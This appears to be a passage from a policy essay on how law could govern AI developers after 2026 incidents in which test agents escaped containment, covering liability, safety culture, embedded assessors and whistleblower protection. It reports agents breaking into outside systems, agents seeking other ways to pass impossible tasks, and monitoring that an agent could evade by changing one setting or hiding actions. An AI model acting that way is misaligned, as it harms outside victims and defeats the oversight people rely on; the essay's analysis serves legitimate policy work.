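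Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, but a report describing hundreds of agents on an internal download service could come from only a handful of companies. ASRS also mostly protects individuals from losing their licences, whereas a developer wants protection for the company. An AI version could start by covering staff, who often know about a problem before the company has formally classified it.

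### What victims would give up

Limiting the use of reports as evidence deprives a victim of the developer's own account of what went wrong, which may be the clearest available. The loss is small if the victim can still get the logs through the court, but large if the protection extends to everything derived from the report, as it does for FAA penalties, because nearly all the evidence about an escaped agent comes from the developer. The rules on air crashes are a better compromise. People suing over a crash can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the probable cause, but they can use its factual findings. An AI law could keep a developer's explanation of an incident out of court while leaving the times, addresses and logs available.

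American evidence law already has a narrower protection of this kind. A plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. OpenAI's tighter network settings would probably fall under this rule.

Reducing fines would take less from victims than waiving punitive damages, because fines normally go to the state. If a company gets a lower fine for reporting within three days, the hosting company can still claim its $100,000. Victims do lose some protection against future harm, since a company that knows it can avoid a fine by reporting has less reason to prevent the incident. That loss is worth accepting for a near miss, but not for a break-in that staff saw coming. Waiving punitive damages would also undo much of Weil's scheme.

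A safe harbour from civil suits would burden victims most, because they would have to bear losses that someone else caused. For example, the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from some suits over AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, provided that the developer publishes specified information about its model. A patient would then have to rely on a claim against the doctor, but a third party whose server an AI agent has entered would have no such professional to sue.

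A safe harbour can easily be generous enough to defeat its purpose, as the isolation example shows. If reporting an incident freed the company from all liability, isolating its network would save it nothing, and it would leave the network open. Halving the damages would also be too generous. With tracing at 80 per cent, isolation would then save $1.6 million in expected liability, less than its $2 million cost. The law could reduce damages by at most 37.5 per cent before the company stopped isolating its network.

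A safer arrangement would exempt developers from fines only if they reported promptly and also told the outsiders affected, and would still require them to compensate victims. Victims would then lose very little, and they would learn whom to ask for payment.

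## Why rules from above set only coarse limits in entrepreneurial companies

A company can earn leniency for prompt reporting only if somebody on its staff recognises an incident and passes it on. A law can demand this, but the people who have to do it are busy, work to deadlines and mostly decide for themselves what deserves attention. The main objection to common duties starts from their situation. As an argument, it runs roughly like this:

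1. The risk in a test depends mostly on many small decisions, such as how to set up a network or whether to look into an alert.
2. In an entrepreneurial company, staff make these decisions with wide freedom, and executives and officials see few of them.
3. A rule can govern only conduct that its author can describe in advance and that somebody can check.
4. A rule can therefore forbid gross misconduct, but it cannot specify care in everyday decisions.

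On this view, a law can stop a company from doing something obviously dangerous, but a careful company and a careless one could both stay within the law. The habits of their staff would account for most of the difference between them.

### One rule and the decisions it leaves open

Suppose a law banned tests from reaching outside systems. Taken literally, it would stop an agent from installing ordinary public software, so legislators would have to add a qualifier like "without permission". The law would then prohibit a result without specifying any of the precautions needed to avoid it. Staff would still have to make decisions like those in the table, which come from the incidents of 2026.

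| Decision | Quick option | What followed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **How agents download software** | Send all requests through one internal service | OpenAI's agents left each other messages there |
| **Credentials** | Give many agents the same one | It was harder to tell which agent had done what |
| **Choice of tasks** | Keep tasks that no model has ever solved | Agents stuck on them looked for other ways to pass |
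| **Name of an invented target** | Pick one that sounds real | Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company with a matching web address |
| **A contractor's network** | Assume that it is closed | Anthropic's models had a live internet connection |
| **An unclear alert** | Let the run continue | OpenAI missed an early warning |

None of these options looks reckless by itself. Sharing a credential saves time, and people can't tell a very hard task from an impossible one until some model solves it. No one at either company meant to break the hypothetical rule, either. OpenAI intended its agents to work in isolation, and Anthropic thought the connection was closed. A rule changes little when people believe they already follow it, unless the penalty is large enough to make them check.

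Legislators could instead write the precautions into the law, starting with a separate credential for each agent. But to prevent the July attack this way, they would have had to foresee that agents would turn a download service into a message board, something OpenAI did not foresee even though it ran the service.

### How people at OpenAI describe their work

Calvin French-Owen, a software entrepreneur, joined OpenAI in May 2024, stayed about a year and helped build Codex, its coding agent. In July 2025 he posted *Reflections on OpenAI* on his website, calv.info. Willison (2025) found it full of detail about the company's culture that he had not seen elsewhere.

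The staff grew from about 1,000 to more than 3,000 in that year. When French-Owen arrived and asked about the plan for the next quarter, he learned that none existed, though the company later introduced one. A colleague told him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive". Small groups started projects "without asking permission", and others joined if the work looked promising. Three or four prototypes of Codex were circulating before the company decided to launch it, and the final team went from the first line of code to a public product in seven weeks.

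The team that does the work usually makes the technical decisions, so French-Owen came across about half a dozen separate code libraries for things like running agents. If a law required companies to log every agent's actions, somebody would have to find each of these libraries and add the logging. A regulator would also worry about his observation that a problem people consider boring or solved probably won't get worked on. Checking network settings could be neglected because it is fairly boring, and containment because it looks solved until an agent gets out.

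But French-Owen also gives evidence against the objection. Executives followed the work closely and often joined discussions on Slack, the messaging service the whole company relied on. Many people worked on safety, and everyone he met was trying to do the right thing. He calls his view a "little window", warns that teams differ a lot, and left about a year before the Hugging Face attack. His post is therefore good evidence of how OpenAI built products in 2025 but much weaker evidence of how it ran security tests in 2026.

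David Robinson worked closer to safety and is far more critical. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft the Preparedness Framework (the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities) and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. On 3 October 2026, just after resigning, he published the essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes his central claim, that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture.

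Robinson writes that his colleagues "try to make good choices", in a passage quoted in *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*. He blames the rush from one launch to the next, and the habit of releasing a system, watching for problems and then improving its safeguards, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson thinks this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the models become more capable.

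Iterative deployment is about released products, and the July attack came out of a test. But OpenAI's quick restart after the takeover of its download service suggests that it ran its tests in much the same spirit. Fixing problems after they occur is a reasonable way to improve an app, but with hacking agents, each problem may harm people outside the company.

Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI companys culture is broken* quotes Robinson, who saw what went wrong in 2026, as calling it "typical of the industry, given the speed and flexibility with which people operate". This is close to the second step of the objection. His remedies are harder to reconcile with it. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports his view that AI companies should draw on safety expertise from other fields and need new science to ensure that more capable models behave safely when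 nobody is watching. He wants AI laboratories to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, which are among the most heavily regulated workplaces. Perhaps he means only that rules are not enough, which is much easier to defend than the idea that they matter little.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it had recently done both. It also told Mint that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

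Complaints like Robinson's go back some years. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, left in 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of the staff. French-Owen, who left on good terms, thought the company took safety more seriously than its critics assume.

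### Warnings that reached the executives

The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the attacks because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*). The Times saw the messages.

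According to DT Next's reprint of the article, the executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees say the company added no security measures. Independent researchers told the Times that they had found flaws exposing OpenAI's internal messages, and that the company at first disregarded these findings too.

Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said that the company took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting safety issues and had acted immediately on the flaws that outside researchers raised. He also recognised "a need to move faster" on security practices. The researchers and the company disagree about how quickly it responded. There is less conflict over the employees' warnings, because a company can have a channel for concerns and still do nothing about a particular warning.

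The emails fit the culture objection less well than they might seem to. The objection assumes that knowledge of the danger stays with junior staff, hidden from executives and officials, but here it had reached the top of the company. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security. If that is right, much depended on a few identifiable people, whom a law can reach fairly easily, though it would still have to make them worry more about an escape than about a late launch.

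It is also unclear how much the extra monitoring would have achieved, since staff let the run continue after the alert of 27 June.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of the company, told the Times that this was "in some sense" a problem specific to OpenAI, which he thinks had very bad security and sloppy training practices. He added that its rivals were not much better. California's SB 53 had applied to the large developers since January, so a real difference between them would support the idea that care can vary a lot under the same law. But the number of known incidents can't establish such a difference, because it also depends on how many tests each company ran and how hard it looked for incidents afterwards.

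### Knowledge that officials cannot collect

The objection's second and third steps have a long history in economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never run an economy well, because much of the knowledge they would need concerns particular circumstances of time and place. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Such knowledge is scattered among many people and soon goes out of date, and nobody can turn it into statistics for a planner. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions.

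An engineer who sets up a hacking test may know that the contractor's last environment arrived with the wrong settings, or that a colleague muted an alert because it went off too often. Neither fact is likely to appear in a safety plan, and the test would be over before an official thought to ask about them.

Another part of Hayek's argument, however, weakens the objection. People on the spot know their own circumstances but not everyone else's, and in a market they learn about the rest from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users economise without needing to know why. But an engineer can't learn from any price what a break-in would cost a small web-hosting company. The engineer therefore uses local knowledge to serve the employer's aims and gives little weight to the outsider's losses. Dispersed knowledge is a good argument against detailed instructions from officials,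 but it does little to show that the company shouldn't have to pay for the damage.

### How people get used to danger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. In unusually cold weather, rubber seals called O-rings had failed to hold back hot gas in one of the booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan went through NASA's records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and concluded that managers had not knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule, as many people had assumed they had.

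Engineers had found heat damage to an O-ring as early as 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, although the design did not allow for any. They studied it and decided that the seals still had a sufficient safety margin, so the shuttle flew again. Later flights caused more damage, some of it worse, and each safe return made a slightly larger departure from the design look acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

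The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against flying in such cold. NASA managers challenged their reasoning, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and the launch went ahead. According to Vaughan, the people involved were following NASA's procedures. More procedures of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the staff had gradually changed what they considered an acceptable risk.

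OpenAI's handling of the German-language wiki looks similar, because the company treated an intrusion on a stranger's website as a familiar research finding. The comparison is tentative, since Vaughan worked from years of memos and testimony, while the public knows very little about what OpenAI's staff were thinking in spring 2026.

NASA was a government agency with many formal reviews and signatures, and it was very unlike a start-up. If deviance became normal even there, entrepreneurial culture and wide freedom for staff can't be the whole explanation.

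In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pictured everyday work as movement inside a space bounded by bankruptcy, exhaustion and accidents. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, while staff try to avoid exhaustion by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both tend to bring the work closer to an accident, because people notice overspending and tiredness every day but often can't see where safe operation ends. An ordinary variation in someone's behaviour may then be enough to trigger an accident, without anyone having decided to take a large risk.

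The answer that OpenAI's executives reportedly gave the two employees clearly illustrates the pressure for efficiency. The shared credentials look like one of the easier ways to do a job, although nobody has publicly explained why the company chose them.

Rasmussen also pointed out that when a system has layers of redundancy, as Robinson recommends, one layer can fail without any visible effect, so staff may not notice that it has decayed. A company could have four safeguards and neglect each one because the other three seem to be in place. Redundancy works only if somebody keeps testing each layer separately. Rasmussen's remedy was to make the limits of safe operation visible to the people working near them, rather than to write more instructions.

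### Compliance on paper

A company can also obey a law without changing much. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left open what American employers had to do about it. For *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, used a survey of 346 organisations to trace when they created equal-opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination rules. Such structures can signal to courts and the public that an employer takes the law seriously, whether or not it hires or promotes anyone differently. Scholars call this symbolic compliance. Edelman and her colleagues later found that judges increasingly accepted the structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without examining how well they worked.

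AI law leaves plenty of room for the same thing. A duty to have "reasonable safeguards" is at least as vague as a ban on discrimination. A company could set up all four layers of the White House accord and still tell worried employees that the test must go ahead. OpenAI's reply to the Times has the same weakness, since the existence of internal channels does not show what happens to the concerns raised through them.

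Structures can have effects, however. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces over about three decades. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black Americans in management. Gains were larger at workplaces that made particular people or committees responsible for the results. The study was observational, so other differences between the workplaces may explain some of the pattern, but it suggests that a structure is more likely to have an effect when someone is accountable for its results.

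### A reporting duty in American hospitals

The best evidence that a reporting system does not by itself produce reports comes from health care. Hospitals that take part in Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for people over 65, must track and analyse events in which care harms patients. In January 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published a study of how well they did this, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*.

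The inspector general's office already had a nationally representative sample of 780 Medicare patients discharged from hospital in October 2008. Doctors had reviewed the patients' medical records and identified the cases in which care had caused harm. For the new study, investigators asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had recorded those events. The design is strong because it compares the reports with harm that outsiders found independently, and does not rely on staff to say how often they report.

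Every hospital had a reporting system, but staff reported only an estimated 14 per cent of the events. According to hospital administrators, staff had not recognised 62 per cent of the events as reportable, and another 25 per cent were of a kind that staff usually reported but had missed (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). The hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events in the sample and changed a policy after five.

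An inspector who checked only whether each hospital had a system would have passed all of them. An AI developer could likewise have a reporting form, a policy and a responsible officer, and still report only a small fraction of what it should to the government.

But the study supports the culture objection only in part. Most of the gap arose because staff did not know what to report, and the inspector general recommended that federal agencies draw up a list of reportable events. A clearer rule from above might well have closed part of the gap. OpenAI's lack of a standard for reporting misalignment is much the same problem. The 25 per cent fits the objection better, since staff normally reported such events and this time did not. AI companies also have an advantage over hospitals, because agents leave logs that someone can search without waiting for a colleague to fill in a form.

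### What coarse limits can still prevent

Some decisions in testing are large, rare and easy to describe. A law can forbid a company from running a hacking agent without its usual safeguards unless someone on duty can stop it, or from continuing a run once the company knows that an agent has entered someone else's system. An official could enforce either rule without understanding how the test works. A rule about stopping would have applied to OpenAI's training run of 20 September, which continued for two hours after the alarm.

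How much such limits help depends on how much of the risk comes from gross mistakes. Suppose a test involves 100 small decisions, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of letting an agent out, and one grossly careless choice with a 10 per cent chance. If the chances are independent, an agent gets out in 18.6 per cent of such tests. The table compares the effect of a rule against the grossly careless choice with that of better habits that halve the risk of every small decision.

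| | Small risks unchanged | Small risks halved |
|---|---|---|
| **Gross choice allowed** | 18.6% | 14.4% |
| **Gross choice forbidden** | 9.5% | 4.9% |

With these invented numbers, the coarse rule achieves more than better habits do, although it governs only one decision out of 101. If the gross choice were less dangerous, better habits would achieve more than the rule. Nobody has measured the real proportions. The small risks are also unlikely to be independent, because a tight deadline makes many decisions worse at once. Culture is therefore probably more important than the table shows.

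The objection still applies to the 9.5 per cent that remains despite the rule. Anthropic's break-ins mostly fall into this part, because a misunderstanding with a contractor about network access is careless but hardly gross misconduct. OpenAI's response to the alert of 27 June probably falls into it too.

### Liability without detailed instructions

The third step of the objection, that a rule must describe conduct in advance, is true of a safety code but not of negligence law, which judges care after the event. In Hayek's terms, damages put a price on strangers' losses, and the developer chooses its own precautions beforehand, using local knowledge that officials lack.

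Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, took a similar position in the argument over whether to slow AI development. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he pointed to the civil and criminal liability companies may face for rogue agents, and called the worries of Anthropic's chief executive a "distraction". Huang said that if AI experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down". Nvidia sells most of the chips the laboratories use, so he has an interest in their not slowing down, but his point about liability does not depend on that interest.

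This is probably the strongest reply to the objection, but it leaves part of the problem unsolved inside the company. A court may order the company to pay years after the event, while the engineer setting up tomorrow's test has a deadline this week. Executives have to respond to the remote risk of damages by giving engineers time to check settings and authority to stop a run. They have little financial reason to do so if victims can't trace the harm, as the isolation example showed.

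Drift is also hard to challenge in court. If each decision was only slightly worse than the one before, a claimant may struggle to show when the company became negligent. And if judges treat AI developers as they treated the employers in Edelman's research, they could count a well-written safety plan as care even if no one followed it.

### Whether penalties change habits

Severe penalties can change a company's culture. In nuclear power, one of Robinson's two models, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry had set up to police itself, had criticised the plant for years with little result. The shutdown lasted about two years, and the owner's chief executive and president both left. In *Hostages of Each Other*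 (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argues that the industry's self-policing worked as well as it did partly because a regulator with real power backed it.

Peach Bottom shows that a penalty can succeed where years of criticism from peers have failed, but that the penalty may have to be large. The $1 million maximum for a violation of SB 53 is tiny compared with the loss of a power plant's income for two years. The operators already knew they were supposed to stay awake, so the rule had done little until somebody enforced it.

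OpenAI has also paused training and notified outsiders since July, though no court had ordered it to. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026). Bad press, the prospect of lawsuits and sincere alarm all gave the company reasons to act, so it is hard to say how much the fear of penalties contributed.

Executives can order a pause in training in a day, but outsiders have almost no evidence about whether engineers then look more carefully at unclear alerts. Penalties can also make engineers' habits worse if staff stop writing down warnings that might end up in court. Much depends on whether employees can raise concerns safely and whether outside observers placed inside the company can see what is going on, both of which the law can influence.

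### Large companies that still work like small ones

The companies that train frontier models are much larger than a handful of people improvising in a garage. OpenAI had more than 3,000 staff by the middle of 2025, and a year later it could pay for the vast search of its own logs. A company of that size can afford isolated test networks, overnight cover and auditors. Its pauses in training also show that executives can stop work across the company when they want to, so it seems unlikely that staff freedom puts testing beyond anyone's control.

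But a company can grow faster than its habits mature. If OpenAI went from about 1,000 people to 3,000 in a year, roughly two thirds of its staff had been there for less than a year, which fits French-Owen's remark that after one year he was in the top 30 per cent by length of service. Robinson, after three and a half years, was among the longest-serving employees, according to Bot Mutiny. New staff usually pick up careful habits from experienced colleagues, and OpenAI had about two newcomers for every colleague who could have taught them. French-Owen also found it remarkable that such a large company could still change direction so quickly. A company of this size can therefore afford formal controls, but its size doesn't show that the staff have stopped working as they did when it was small.

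This reply does not hold for companies that really are small. The staff of a start-up that tests a rented model have all the freedom French-Owen describes, and the start-up probably has no security team to notice when something gets out.

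## Ways to influence conduct inside the company

A law can require an AI company to decide in advance who handles alerts, let an outsider check whether that happens, and protect an engineer who complains that it doesn't. Her profession, or a group of rival companies, could also put pressure on her managers. A law can't specify what she should do about every unclear alert, and these tools don't require officials to describe such everyday decisions. Each does need some cooperation from the company.

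### Plans that a company writes for itself

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of work at which they apply. A technology-based rule prescribes a precaution, such as a separate credential for every agent. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as no entry into outside systems, and leaves the method to the company. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage. The company must study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them, and usually keep records of whether it followed the plan.

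In their account, performance rules work well when officials can measure the result, and technology rules work well when companies are similar enough for one precaution to suit them all. Management-based regulation suits cases where results are hard to measure and companies differ. Hacking tests fit fairly well, because an escape may go unnoticed for months and developers run their tests in very different ways. The people who write the plan also know local details that officials don't.

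A rule of this kind requires American meat plants to identify the points where contamination could get in, set a limit for each (such as a minimum cooking temperature), and record their checks. An AI developer could list every route by which an agent might reach the internet and name the person who watches it. Anyone making such a list at OpenAI might have asked whether agents could leave files on the download service as well as fetch them.

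The best evidence on whether compulsory planning changes conduct comes from pollution control. Around 1990, some American states began requiring factories that used large amounts of toxic chemicals to study their processes and plan how to reduce pollution. In Massachusetts, factories had to write the plan but did not have to carry it out. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), by the economist Lori Bennear, uses data on about 31,000 factories to compare changes in toxic releases in the 14 states with such laws with changes elsewhere. Releases fell by nearly 30 per cent more at factories that had to plan.

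That is a large effect for a law that required so little, but it lasted only about six years. Perhaps factories found the cheap improvements in their first plans and had few left to make, or perhaps planning became a formality. The figures also came from the factories' own reports, which were not required below a certain level of chemical use. In a later study, Bennear estimated that such thresholds could account for up to 40 per cent of the decline that Massachusetts factories reported.

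Six years is a long time in AI, so even a temporary effect would be worth having. But if the benefit fades after a few rounds of planning rather than a set time, a developer that revises its plan annually might lose it sooner. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can yield good results, but not reliably enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

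California's SB 53 already uses this approach. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks, responds to critical safety incidents, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework.

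SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but leaves most of the content to the company, which makes vague promises attractive. Suppose one developer promises "appropriate monitoring" of its tests and another promises to stop any run within 15 minutes of an alert about outside traffic. OpenAI's run of 20 September continued for two hours after the alert, so it would clearly have broken the second promise but perhaps not the first. The more careful company would therefore face the greater risk of a fine. Legislators could correct this by setting a minimum, such as requiring every framework to state who can stop a run and how quickly.

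In an entrepreneurial company, the plan may also be out of date. OpenAI had several code libraries for running agents in 2025, according to former engineer Calvin French-Owen. A policy team could accurately describe one of them while engineers start work on another. The people who run tests would have to help write the plan, and someone would have to check what they actually do.

### Assessors inside the company

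Outside evaluators have mostly tested finished or nearly finished models over the internet, which tells them little about how a company monitors its own agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing evaluators in the developer's offices, with roughly the same access to internal systems, documents and staff as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. Banks and nuclear plants already host outside inspectors in this way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant.

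METR had such access during a three-week trial at Anthropic in March 2026, and found that an agent could avoid the company's monitoring entirely by changing a single setting. The monitoring covered only activity that another piece of software had labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the setting changed that label. METR called such flaws "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. An official reading the company's safety framework would almost certainly not have found one.

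Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment because companies keep changing their models, permissions and monitoring. In the meantime, assessors would visit periodically and after serious incidents. They also discuss unannounced visits, which give staff no time to prepare. Assessors would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because it dislikes them, and the assessors would state whether the removals affect their conclusions. Serious problems that the company left unresolved would go to its board and, in the worst cases, eventually to a government body.

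The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators employee-like access. The table compares those proposals with the terms agreed since. The column on METR and Redwood Research describes a trial the two groups ran at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, separately from their investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

| | Charnock and colleagues' proposal | METR at Anthropic, announced in October | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November |
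|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Continuous | Pledged as ongoing | Three weeks | Four months |
| **Assessors** | Enough to cover monitoring, security and model behaviour | Six | Two | Six |
| **Limits on access** | Any refusal needs a specific reason | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Escorts on site; some technical staff | Selected material; staff need approval in advance |
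| **Publication** | Detailed report every three months | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Broad summary of a 61-page report | Two reports |
| **Redactions** | Narrow, with their effect explained | Narrow; METR can dispute them publicly | OpenAI could redact; the assessors could not disclose where | Not for being unfavourable; Apollo can explain their effect |

Anthropic's terms come closest to the proposal. The company announced them on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes two lower tiers of access for other evaluators. In the lowest tier, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, has this lowest tier of access.

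In the summer trial at OpenAI, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood found serious weaknesses within three weeks. One was an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes, and a continuous assessment would let them do so.

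In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers models' attempts to subvert the controls on them during training, evaluation and internal use. Both pilots address useful questions, but either could miss a contractor's open network connection.

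Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that "Nobody has access to internal Slack" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). French-Owen found that most of OpenAI's work happened on Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

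If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to bring the company in before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo may at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. He considers the partners credible and welcomes the programme, but thinks it falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised. That seems fair, because an engineer worried about a muted alert is unlikely to mention it to an assessor who must then tell the company.

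### Assessors who depend on the company

The developers choose their own assessors. CNA reports that experts see this as a threat to the assessors' independence, and that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Even an assessor that takes no fee needs access for its research and reputation, and may lose that access if it embarrasses the developer. One of Anthropic's criteria is that evaluators hold no equity in the company, but one evaluator it chose, the consultancy Accenture, has been its commercial partner since December 2025.

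An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this kind of dependence can matter. Factories there had to commission pollution audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change this system for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories, as described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They assigned auditors to those factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other inspectors recheck some readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

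Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, while independent checks found that 59 per cent did. The new arrangement made auditors 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. The factories in that group also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected honest reports. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show which mattered most. Rechecking is harder in AI, because assessors have to judge whether monitoring is adequate and can't simply measure it.

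Charnock and colleagues also suggest that assessors could disclose their financial and personal ties, rotate between companies, and wait for a set period before taking a job with a developer they assessed. Rotation is difficult because each new team has to learn the company's systems from the beginning, and few people have the skills. Periodic review by colleagues who work outside the developer's offices would be less demanding, and would help if assessors had grown too friendly with the developer's staff.

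A government could also decide who qualifies as an assessor. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would create an under secretary of commerce who could license independent organisations to assess developers. According to WLRN, the secretary of commerce could also suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed would face penalties. Licensing would help to exclude incompetent assessors, but if developers still chose and paid the licensed firms, the assessors would depend on their clients much as the auditors in Gujarat did.

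The Act also places much of the responsibility on one official. In an early reaction, *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi worried that nobody could enforce the law if the under secretary was not interested in doing so, because the July text would permanently override the states. He had not yet read the whole bill, and the version Lori Trahan outlined in November would leave stricter state laws in place, but his concern about relying on a single enforcer still deserves attention.

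Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will make each large developer "retain a third party" once a year to audit whether it has met the law's requirements for safety frameworks (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). The state would learn whether a company follows its own plan, which California has no systematic way to find out. But the auditor checks compliance, so a company with a vague plan may pass easily. "Retain" also suggests that the developer will choose and pay the auditor.

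A fast-moving company can frustrate an audit in other ways, many of them unintentional. A new team may start running agents on a system the assessor has never heard of. Staff may move awkward conversations to a private channel. Six assessors can't follow thousands of employees, and an annual auditor could find that most of the systems in the previous report no longer exist. Assessors can keep up only if staff volunteer information, which they will do only if it is safe.

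### Protection for staff who speak up

SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this, but does not have to be right. The protection covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues in the protected group who have authority to investigate or correct the problem.

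Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same for other legitimate reasons.

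The law limits both who is protected and which warnings count. An engineer on a product team who notices an agent leaving its test may have no formal responsibility for safety, and so may not be protected. In a company where people move between projects, even the staff may not know who has that responsibility. Other California laws protect any employee who reports a violation of law, but a careless test may not be illegal. "Catastrophic risk" also has the same very high threshold as in the reporting duty, so a warning that agents might break into a small company's server could fail to meet it.

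The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers raises the question of whom staff may talk to. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. To find the source of the leak, OpenAI's security staff questioned several employees, including Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and examined their phones.

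OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing information about model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Greenblatt had worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which Korbak was one of OpenAI's contacts. Investigators found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, a private messaging app. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week after questioning them.

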